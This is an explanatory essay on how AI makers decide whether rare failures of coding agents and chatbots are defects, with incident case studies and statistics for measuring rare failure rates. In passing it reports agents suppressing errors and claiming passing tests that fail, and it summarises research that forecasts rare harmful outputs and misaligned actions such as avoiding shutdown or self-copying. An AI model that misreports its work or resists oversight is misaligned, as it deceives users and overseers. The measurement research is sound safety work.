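# When a rare failure of an AI tool counts as a defect

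## What a session, a failure and a defect are

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf. Coding agents and chat assistants usually work, and some of their failures are very rare. In October 2025, OpenAI described one such failure in its coding agent, Codex, which would begin an answer in English and switch to another language partway through. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, put the share of affected sessions below 0.25% and traced the switching to a bug in the code that constrains the model's sampling.

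It is not obvious whether the maker of such a tool should act on a failure of that size. Anyone who saw the stray Korean would call it a mistake, but a user who gets it can ask again, and the engineers who would have to investigate it have more common complaints to deal with. Language models also occasionally produce odd output when nothing in the system has broken, so a maker that investigated every oddity would never finish. To decide whether to act, people first need to agree on what they are counting.

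### The basic terms

A **request** is one call to the model, which returns one response. A question to a chat assistant often takes a single request. A coding agent makes many more because it runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex. The program sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, a list of tools and the user's message. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin notes that there can be hundreds of tool calls before the final message.

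A **session** is one continuous piece of work with the tool, made up of one or more requests. For example, a developer who asks the agent to fix a failing test, looks at the change, asks for another attempt and closes the terminal has completed one session. The **per-session failure rate** is the share of sessions in which a named failure happens at least once. If one Korean sentence appears in a session of 300 requests, a third of one percent of the requests failed, but the whole session counts as failed. Per-request and per-session percentages therefore cannot be compared without a conversion.

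The maker also needs a rule for where a session ends, because a developer might leave the agent open over lunch and carry on afterwards. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes a fault in its coding agent that began only after a pause of more than an hour. If Anthropic had recorded the resumed work as a new session, the fault would have appeared to affect new sessions, and its link to the pause would have been harder to see.

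The **harness** is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) similarly defines the harness as everything in the agent except the base model, including prompt templates, tool specifications and configuration files. The Codex harness runs the loop described above. It also replaces a conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once. This step is called compaction.

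A failure needs a description precise enough that two people reading the same session would agree on whether it occurred. "Switches language" is too broad, because it would also cover a session in which a developer asked for an error message in Korean and got one. Whether the two people agree can also depend on where they look. Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents separates the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. A coding agent's last message may read "all tests pass" while the tests still fail, so someone counting from final messages alone would score that session as a success.

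A **baseline** is the failure rate before a change, or the normal rate with which a new one is compared. A **regression** is a worsening from the baseline caused by a change to the system. Suppose 2% of sessions ended in a broken build before a release and 3% after it. The increase is a regression only if the release caused it, and users may instead have brought harder projects that month. Anthropic's engineers found a regression by removing lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time. A limit on message length had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. OpenAI's engineers found two extra newline characters in the prompt around the list of tools, but concluded after analysis that the change had not hurt performance, so it was not a regression.

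**Ordinary variation** is the difference in output quality that appears with no change or fault in the system. For example, the same agent may fix a bug on Monday and miss the same bug on Tuesday.

**Severity** is how much harm one occurrence does, including whether the user can undo it. A stray Korean sentence confuses the user for a moment. Tibo also describes sessions in which Codex failed to apply an edit, deleted the file and started to recreate it. If something interrupts Codex before it recreates the file, the developer loses that file, and the severity depends on whether another copy exists.

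A **defect** is a failure that the maker judges it should correct. This makes the term narrower than "bug" as researchers tend to use it. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026), a paper on reproducing such problems automatically, defines a harness bug as a user-reported problem with the agent's own machinery, such as its tool calls or its memory, and even includes feature requests. The definition depends on where a problem occurs, regardless of how often, so a problem that affects one session in a million still counts. This works well for sorting reports, but the maker still has to decide which problems to fix.

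### Why the failure rate is not zero

With a conventional program, one reproducible wrong output is normally enough to establish a bug. If a function that adds days to a date returns 30 February for some input, it will return it every time. A developer can replay the input, find the faulty line and check that the error has gone. The number of users affected may influence how soon the developer fixes the bug, but not whether it counts as one. Some conventional bugs are intermittent, for instance when two processes write to the same memory in an unpredictable order, but engineers still expect the corrected program to be right every time.

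There is no basis for that expectation with a language model, partly because chance is built into how it writes. For each next token (a word or a piece of one), the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the system then uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Makers usually exclude the least likely candidates. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's system considers only the most likely candidates, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. This removes most nonsense but not plausible wrong choices, such as a call to a function that existed in last year's version of a library but has since been removed.

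Even at a setting called temperature zero, where the system always takes the most likely token, the same prompt can give different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which depends on how many other people are using the service. The server repeats the computation exactly when given exactly the same set of requests, but a user sees only their own prompt and an answer that changes.

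Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' results vary between identical runs. They ran agents built from three models and two harnesses ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests, for a total of 60,000 attempts across different temperature settings. The share of issues solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs of the same configuration. Results varied even at temperature zero. Two attempts at the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small difference then grew into a different approach to the problem. The best of these agents solved about 64% of the issues, so the results of stronger agents may vary by a different amount.

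Users also add variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted accuracy by a median of 7.5 points across the tasks tested. Two developers who want the same thing can therefore have different chances of success because one of them wrote a bulleted list. Some requests are also ambiguous, and even a careful interpretation of them will not match what some users meant.

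The more steps a session has, the more likely it is to include a failure. If each step fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With an invented p of 0.01%, a session of 300 steps has about a 3% chance of at least one failure. Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. A model that gets an error message back from a tool can try again, and Anthropic observed that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. But an early mistake stays in the prompt for every later request, where it can mislead the model again.

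Many of these failures produce no crash or error message. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and found that the agents repeatedly wrote code that suppressed errors to keep the application running. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) compared bug reports for agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, with reports for older deep-learning frameworks. Crashes made up 51.4% of the symptoms in the deep-learning reports but 5.5% in the agent reports, so a maker that looks only for crashes will miss most failures.

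So we shouldn't by default expect an AI tool as a whole to have zero failures, but any particular failure may still be avoidable. The language switching in Codex looked like random noise from sampling, but it was caused by a bug. When a user of OpenAI's forum reported unrelated Chinese text in Codex, a reply in the thread *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* said such noise was sometimes unavoidable. In another thread, *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output*, a user saw Chinese characters from one version of the model, only in long conversations, and none when an earlier version attempted the same task. One user's comparison proves little, but an engineer can test it before accepting that the characters appeared by chance.

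### Where a rare failure can come from

Serving infrastructure is the layer of servers, chips and low-level software that runs the model and routes requests to it. A fault in this layer may depend on which machine takes the request and what else that machine is doing, neither of which the user can see. Anthropic describes a compiler bug that could let a prompt work on one request and fail on the next. Turning on debugging tools could also change the bug's behaviour. Users cannot reproduce such a fault at will, but engineers have a better chance if their logs record which hardware produced each bad response. Once engineers know the cause, they can roll back a change or take machines out of service, as OpenAI did with some older hardware, and users get the repair without installing anything.

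Faults in the harness tend to depend on the state of the session. The Claude Code fault discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, but only after the session had sat idle for over an hour. Someone who pasted the same prompt into a fresh session would have seen nothing wrong. An engineer who knows the trigger can recreate the fault, but Anthropic took more than a week to find the trigger. Running the model without the harness helps to locate the fault. Anthropic confirmed that the problem did not affect direct access through its programming interface, and Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, therefore concluded that the models themselves were not at fault. Fixing a harness fault means editing code or instructions, and a tool on the user's own machine then needs a new version.

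Learned behaviour sits in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is present wherever the model is used. It can be reproduced only as a rate. A single attempt may not show it, but each set of ten thousand attempts under the same conditions will show it in roughly the same proportion. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to a training reward that had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. The company removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so engineers added an instruction to the Codex prompt as a stopgap for that model. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin mentions back, so the habit evidently remained in the weights.

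These sources can combine, and then even the tool's maintainers may disagree about what to repair. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, examined 255 bugs from four open-source agent projects that appeared only when the harness mishandled a particular model response. When a model supplied a badly formed value to a tool, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases, while Gemini-CLI most often passed the error back to the model and retried in a loop. Users attributed the bug to the harness, or submitted a change to it, in 168 of the 255 cases. Developers merged a harness change in 62 cases and attributed 39 to the model. In 116, they joined the discussion but did not settle on where to make the repair. In one Codex case, the agent had overwritten a user's own edits. The user proposed that the harness check file versions first, and an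 OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem needed fixing in the model.

*Pairing Matters* (2026) groups 1,100 failed coding runs by model, harness and the pairing of the two. Its categories include runs in which the model finished a patch and the harness then lost or invalidated it. In a count of failed tasks, these runs would count against the model.

### What the decision turns on

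Whether a rare failure is a defect depends on how many people it affects, how bad one occurrence is, and whether it has a cause that someone can remove.

The number of people affected depends on how much a tool is used as well as on its failure rate. A rate of 0.25% means two or three failed sessions a month for a tool with a thousand sessions, and 250,000 for one with a hundred million. A count of failures also does not measure harm. For example, a service level objective, a stated target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding in 28 days, treats a garbled sentence and a deleted file alike if both count as failed requests.

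A rare and mild failure can still count as a defect if its cause can be removed. Once OpenAI's engineers had found the bug behind the language switching, fixing it took little effort compared with the trouble of leaving it in place for every later session. Most wrong guesses about ambiguous requests don't come from a bug like this, and a maker may reasonably accept a much higher rate of them. A severe failure can also justify action before its cause is removed. In the case of the deleted files, OpenAI planned to train the behaviour out of future models and to limit the riskiest sequences of edits in the meantime.

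## How many people a small failure rate reaches

To find out how many failures to expect, a maker multiplies the number of sessions by the per-session failure rate:

expected failures = sessions × rate

At a failure rate of 0.25%, a million sessions will contain about 2,500 failures. The calculation needs an **exposure**, the number of sessions or people the failure could affect over a stated period. Without one, nobody can tell from a percentage whether a bug reached dozens of people or hundreds of thousands.

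An individual user will care more about their own chance of meeting the failure. The formula for the steps within a session also works for whole sessions, with p as the per-session failure rate and n as the number of sessions:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each session fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.25%, a person has about a 2.5% chance of meeting the failure in 10 sessions, about 22% in 100, and about 92% in 1,000. The chance first exceeds 50% at 277 sessions.

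The same 2,500 failures can affect very different shares of users. Suppose a million people have one session each (the user counts here are invented). The failures affect 2,500 of them, or 0.25%. If 10,000 developers have 100 sessions each instead, the failures affect about 2,200 of them, or 22%, and about 260 experience more than one.

### Anthropic's misrouting bug

In August 2025, Anthropic had servers ready for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens at once. On 5 August, a bug began sending some ordinary, shorter requests to those servers, and the responses got worse. The bug first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over a service's machines, unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong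 servers. Anthropic deployed corrected routing on 4 September and finished extending it to all platforms on 18 September. Two other bugs overlapped with this one.

About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Misrouting was much less of a problem for customers who used the same model through a cloud company. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004%, or four in a million, on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

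On 9 September, Anthropic reported in an early notice on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that the bug had degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with a growing impact from 29 August. The notice did not give the share of users affected. Its description was fair for most of the period, but a developer who read it would hardly have guessed that the bug had reached nearly a third of Claude Code users.

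A failure rate below 1% per request can affect a large share of users simply because each user makes many requests. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of failing, a user would have about a 30% chance of at least one bad response after 45 requests, which a coding agent can make in a single session. After 300 requests, the chance would be about 91%.

But 45 is not an estimate of how many requests these users made. The 0.8% describes all Sonnet 4 requests, while the 30% describes users of one product. The rate also changed over the month. When it changes, the chance of escaping has to be worked out for each request and then multiplied together:

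1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A user who made 20 requests in the early weeks, when the failure rate was 0.8%, would have had a 15% chance of at least one bad response. Two more requests in the worst hour, when the rate was 16%, would have raised that chance to 40% (the request counts are invented). Two users who made the same number of requests could have faced quite different risks if one worked only in mid-August and the other only on 31 August.

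### When the same people get the failures

The formula also assumes that getting one bad response doesn't make a user more likely to get another. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. Bad responses therefore came in groups, and some users got many of them.

Suppose 1,000 users make 100 requests each, in five conversations of 20, and 0.8% of all requests go wrong. That produces 800 bad responses on average, whether they are spread across many users or concentrated among a few. The table gives the expected number of users who receive at least one bad response if requests fail independently, if all the requests in a conversation succeed or fail together, and if all of a user's requests succeed or fail together.

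| What chance decides on | Users affected | Bad responses per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Each request | about 552 | about 1.4 |
| Each conversation | about 39 | about 20 |
| Each user | 8 | 100 |

When failures cluster among the same people, fewer people are affected, but each of them gets more failures. A maker that uses the formula for independent failures will then overestimate how many people a bug has reached and underestimate how often it has affected each of them.

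The total harm can also change, even though the number of bad responses does not. Someone who gets one bad answer in a hundred can usually ask again, but someone whose whole conversation has gone to the wrong server will probably get another answer from the same server. A developer might lose an afternoon to twenty bad answers in a row, whereas twenty developers with one bad answer each might lose a minute apiece. Concentrating bad answers in one conversation can also reduce the harm, because a developer who sees several may give up on that conversation and start a new one.

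The 30% figure counts a user with one misrouted message the same as a user with hundreds. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that sticky routing made the problem worse for some users, but it did not report how many users had one bad message, how many had a few and how many had most of their work affected. The figure could therefore mean that many people had a minor annoyance, or that a smaller group had a serious problem while the rest barely noticed.

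Sticky routing is only one cause of clustering. The Claude Code fault that followed an idle hour also clustered because, as Willison noted, it lasted for the rest of the session once it began. A customer's platform can also set the risk for all of their requests. If requests were independent, a customer who sent 10,000 of them through Vertex AI had less than a 4% chance of any misrouting, at the upper limit Anthropic gave for that platform. On Anthropic's own service, at the initial rate of 0.8%, a customer's chance would have passed 4% within six requests. An average over the two platforms would have misstated the risk for both customers.

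### Failures that need a rare situation

Some failures can occur only when a user is in a particular situation. A chat assistant cannot mishandle a conversation about suicide unless someone starts one. To estimate how many people such a failure reaches, a maker multiplies three numbers:

people affected = users × share in the situation × share of those whom the tool fails

A low overall failure rate can hide frequent failures in a small group of messages where mistakes are dangerous. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thinking or intent. If the model had answered half of those messages badly (a hypothetical share), the failure would have appeared in 0.025% of all messages, a tenth of the 0.25% in the Codex example.

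OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users in each of three situations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The table applies the 2025 shares to the December 2026 number.

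| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | People per week at 1.2 billion users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit indicators) | 1.8 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 0.03% |

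The shares of users are larger than the shares of messages because someone who sends dozens of messages in a week is counted if just one of them is of the relevant kind.

The numbers of people are rough estimates that assume the shares stayed the same while the number of users grew by half. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) made the same assumption when it multiplied 0.15% by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people. OpenAI warned from the start that its estimates might change materially, and Pulitzer Center reports that the company has since repeated the warning. Because these conversations are so rare, a detector with a small error rate can flag many people who are not in distress, and it will also miss some who are. The rows can't be added together, since one person may appear in several. An article quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands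 of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* added the two groups of 0.15% to get 2.4 million people, which is too high if the groups overlap.

These figures measure how many people may need a careful answer, not how many received a bad one. The 1.8 million includes people who tell ChatGPT about a plan to end their life, whether they get a good reply or a dangerous one. To count failures, we also need the share of inadequate responses, which OpenAI did not publish for real use.

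OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of responses falling short of its guidelines by 65% in difficult mental health conversations, 65% in conversations about self-harm and suicide, and about 80% in conversations involving emotional reliance, compared with the version released on 15 August 2025. These are relative improvements. To use invented figures, a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and ten times as many people would still get bad responses in the first case.

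In a test of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's updated model complied with the company's guidelines 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5 model. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases and said the error rates did not represent average traffic. In tests a year later, newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The standard is somewhat uncertain, because the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

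Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of responses were inadequate in real use and that each of the 1.8 million people received 20 relevant responses in a week. If the bad responses were independent, about 18% of these people, or roughly 330,000, would get at least one. If instead some people got 20 bad responses and everyone else got none, 18,000 people would be affected, and each would be much worse off. The same failure rate can therefore affect numbers of people that differ by a factor of 18. An outsider cannot tell whether the real number lies in this range, or where.

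### Whether the total should matter

People disagree about how much these totals matter. After Sholto Douglas of Anthropic apologised and promised customers that the company would do better, an OpenAI employee known as roon praised Anthropic for apologising at all. In a post quoted in thezvi's newsletter *AI #134*, he wrote that slightly worse answers to 0.8% of requests would be "a normal Tuesday at most software companies".

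Roon gave no figures for other companies, so his comparison is hard to check. It also uses the rate from the start of the bug, before the load balancing change, and counts requests rather than users. For a company that aimed to have 99.9% of requests succeed, 0.8% would be eight times the failure rate it allowed. He may be right that the degradation was mild, but Anthropic did not publish a measure of how much worse the misrouted responses were. Even if many companies degrade 0.8% of their requests on an ordinary day, they may still have good reason to fix the problem.

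A better argument on his side is that almost any failure rate produces a large count once a product has enough users. A failure that strikes one person in ten million each week would reach 120 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Reporting the 120 without the rate can make a very safe product sound dangerous. A commenter in the forum thread similarly objected that the mental health figures mean little without a comparison to the general population. People have psychotic episodes whether or not they use ChatGPT, so some of its more than a billion users will be having one in any given week.

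I think the comparison with the general population matters a lot to whether ChatGPT causes distress. If its users show signs of psychosis no more often than similar people who don't use it, the 840,000 are not evidence that it causes distress. But the objection is much weaker against a count of inadequate responses, because the reply came from the maker's product even though the person may have been suicidal before opening the program.

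Jason Nagata, who studies young people's use of technology at the University of California, San Francisco, told reporters that 0.07% can be "quite a few people" when there are hundreds of millions of users, according to MyJoyOnline. The underlying argument is that the maker is responsible for the total risk because its decision to leave a bug in place applies to every session, while each user decides about their own sessions and bears only their own risk.

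Suppose a failure occurs in 0.25% of sessions, each occurrence wastes two minutes, and a repair would take an engineer 40 hours. The repair would save users five minutes over 1,000 sessions, about 83 hours over a million, and about 8,300 hours over a hundred million. It would be a waste of time in the smallest case and obviously worthwhile in the largest. The decision should depend on the total time saved because the repair takes the same time however many people benefit, so a maker with more users should repair rarer failures.

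The user's position is the same in all three cases. Each user loses an average of 0.3 seconds per session to the failure, which is no reason to stop using the tool, even if a hundred million other people sign up.

Totals are less useful for a maker's other decisions. A maker comparing two bugs in the same product can rank them by rate and harm alone, because the number of users multiplies both. The multiplier also cancels out when a remedy slows every session. Suppose a check would prevent the two-minute failure but delay each session by one second. Over a hundred million sessions, users would lose about 28,000 hours to the check and save 8,300. That ratio is the same for any number of sessions, so a large total of failures is no reason to add the check.

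Users need a failure rate that fits their own situation. A developer choosing between Anthropic's service and Vertex AI in August 2025 would have learned little from an average over both. For someone in a suicidal crisis, the relevant rate is the share of people in such a crisis whom ChatGPT answers badly, and that share is no smaller just because these conversations are rare.

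## Measuring a rate too small for ordinary tests

A maker can measure a failure rate before release by running test sessions and counting how many fail. A few hundred sessions are plenty to measure the rate of a failure that happens one time in ten. If the failure is rare, a test of that size will usually find nothing, which is consistent with many different rates.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write code that checks secret tokens with a comparison that always takes the same time, because an ordinary comparison can leak information through how long it takes. A sample of 2,000 completions typically contained no failures, whether it came from the original model or the fine-tuned one, so the test could not show whether the fine-tuning had helped. Direct counting settled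 the question only after a few hundred thousand completions.

### What a clean test rules out

The chance that n independent sessions all succeed is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate. A high p makes a clean test unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

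p ≈ 3/n

After n sessions without a failure, a maker can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, at most 5% of such tests would finish without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Ruling out a rate of 0.25%, the ceiling Tibo gave for language switching in Codex, takes 1,200 sessions without a failure. Ruling out 0.01% takes 30,000, and ruling out one in a million takes 3 million. If each session cost a dollar to run and check (an invented price), the last test would cost $3 million, and the maker would have to pay again after every change that might affect the result.

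A reported rate of 0.0% means little unless the reader knows how many sessions it covers. For example, Reichherzer and colleagues cite an evaluation that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. The rule of three puts the rate below about 0.11% under the conditions of that test, so a product with a million similar sessions a day could still have about a thousand cases daily.

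### When the test finds a few failures

The rule of three applies only to a test with no failures. If k failures occur, the maker can use an exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance. Its lower end is the rate at which k or more would have a 2.5% chance. The table gives the intervals for a test of 10,000 sessions.

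| Failures in 10,000 sessions | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.006% to 0.088% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.048% to 0.18% |
| 100 | 1.0% | about 0.8% to 1.2% |

A common shortcut, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not work at the top of this table. With a single failure, the lower end of the interval is below zero.

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of failures. A maker needs about 100 of them to know the rate to within a fifth of its value, however many sessions that takes. At a rate of 0.25%, that means about 40,000 sessions, compared with 1,200 to rule out a rate that high. At one in a million, it means 100 million. A maker can therefore often run enough sessions to set a ceiling on a rate but not enough to measure it.

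### Sessions that are too alike

These formulas assume that sessions are independent, but makers often run the same tasks many times. Suppose a maker runs 12 tasks 100 times each and sees no failures in the 1,200 sessions. If the sessions are independent, the test rules out a failure rate of 0.25%. If the failure depends entirely on the task, the maker has made only 12 observations, and the test shows only that the failure affects fewer than about 22% of tasks.

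Most failures fall somewhere in between. To adjust for this, statisticians divide the number of sessions by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of sessions in each group, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are. ρ is 0 if outcomes within a group are no more alike than outcomes from different groups, and 1 if they are identical. With m = 100 and an invented ρ of 0.05, the 1,200 sessions carry about as much information as 200 independent ones, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.25% to 1.5%.

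Small changes to an input can greatly change how often a model fails. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) examines failures on problem templates filled in with different names, places and numbers. The names and places made little difference, but for some of the numbers, failures were concentrated at a few values. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested models. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for the worst of the 25 rewordings it was 19%.

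Testers can run one wording of a task a thousand times and still learn very little about how often the tool fails on another wording. To estimate a tool's overall failure rate, it's better to run 1,000 different tasks once each than ten tasks a hundred times each.

### Detecting a change in the rate

Makers often want to know whether a new version fails more than the old one. Suppose the old version fails in 1.00% of sessions and the new one in 1.25%. If the maker runs 28,000 sessions with each, it should expect about 280 failures from the old version and 350 from the new. The difference between two such counts varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(280 + 350), or 25, so the expected difference of 70 is about 2.8 standard deviations.

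A conventional test needs a difference of about that size. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5% of the tests in which nothing has changed, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real change. The general formula for the number of sessions in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. For 1.00% and 1.25%, this comes to about 28,000. One test in five would still miss the change.

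Large changes take far fewer sessions to detect. A rise from 1% to 2% takes only about 2,300 sessions per version. But the number needed grows as failures get rarer. A rise from 0.01% to 0.0125% is also an increase of a quarter, and detecting it takes about 2.8 million sessions per version. If a maker runs a suite of 500 tasks once on each version, a failure rate that starts at 1% would have to reach about 3.7% before the suite had an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

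If the maker already knows the old rate precisely, it needs to test only the new version, and about 13,000 sessions are enough to detect a rise from 1.00% to 1.25%. This works only if the new sessions resemble those used to measure the old rate, which is hard to guarantee in live traffic.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Nobody can read 3 million sessions, so makers use automatic graders, which are often language models themselves. Even a grader that is wrong only one time in a thousand may be too unreliable to measure a rare failure.

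Suppose the true failure rate is 0.01%, and the grader flags every real failure but also 0.1% of the sessions without one. A million sessions will then produce 100 correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one flag in 11 is real, so a maker that treats the flag rate as the failure rate will overestimate failures by a factor of about 11.

In principle, the maker can correct for this:

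true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of real failures caught − false-alarm rate)

Subtracting a false-alarm rate of 0.10% from a flag rate of 0.11% gives the right answer of 0.01%. But if the false-alarm rate were 0.11%, the same flag rate would mean there were no failures. To know the false-alarm rate to within 5%, the maker would have to run the grader on about 1.5 million sessions known to be clean.

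Having people read the flagged sessions is much easier. There are about 1,100 per million, and reading them separates the real failures from the false alarms, but it does not reveal failures the grader missed. To estimate those, the maker can plant known failures among the sessions and count how many the grader catches. If it catches only half, a test with no flags supports a limit of 6/n rather than 3/n.

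False alarms can also inflate published flag rates. Reichherzer and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts and reported that 0.17% were flagged. If the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% (an invented figure), more than half of those flags would be false. When a failure has an exact definition, checking for it with a program can avoid much of this problem. In the secret-token example, a parser checks whether the code contains an ordinary comparison.

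### Forecasting from queries that have not failed yet

An ordinary test records only whether each query succeeded or failed, so a query that would fail once in a hundred attempts can get the same result as one that would fail once in a billion. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a model Meta had trained to refuse such requests. They got harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when they took only the most likely answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

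*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this hidden information to forecast failures in deployment from a much smaller test. It measures a query's **elicitation probability**, the chance that sampling the model on that query produces the unwanted behaviour. The method has five steps.

1. Collect a test set of, say, 1,000 queries from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.
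2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query. One way is to sample many answers and count the bad ones. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, the model's own token probabilities give p directly, without any sampling.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). This spreads out the small probabilities, which would otherwise all sit close to zero.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate the share of queries that score higher, and take the logarithm of that share. Fit a straight line to the ten points.
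5. Extend the line to rarer queries. To forecast the worst query among 100,000, read off the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in a thousand. A straight line through these two points on the score scale halves −log p for every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast probability is then about 3% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 18% for the worst in 100,000. A maker could see no failures in its test and still expect to meet a query in deployment that fails nearly one time in five.

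The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistical study of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, including the bell curve, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold becomes roughly linear in the threshold far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues assume their scores behave this way and check the forecasts against larger sets of queries.

They forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among deployment queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers every query once, which can be high even if no single query is very risky.

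Their tests covered misuse and misaligned actions. For misuse, they had an AI model write queries asking for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to supply specific harmful text. For misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a model into, for example, a sales or medical assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

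They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal fit, which uses a bell curve for all of the scores. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
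| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line did better throughout, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Anthropic's own summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a more favorable figure. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. If the average error covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

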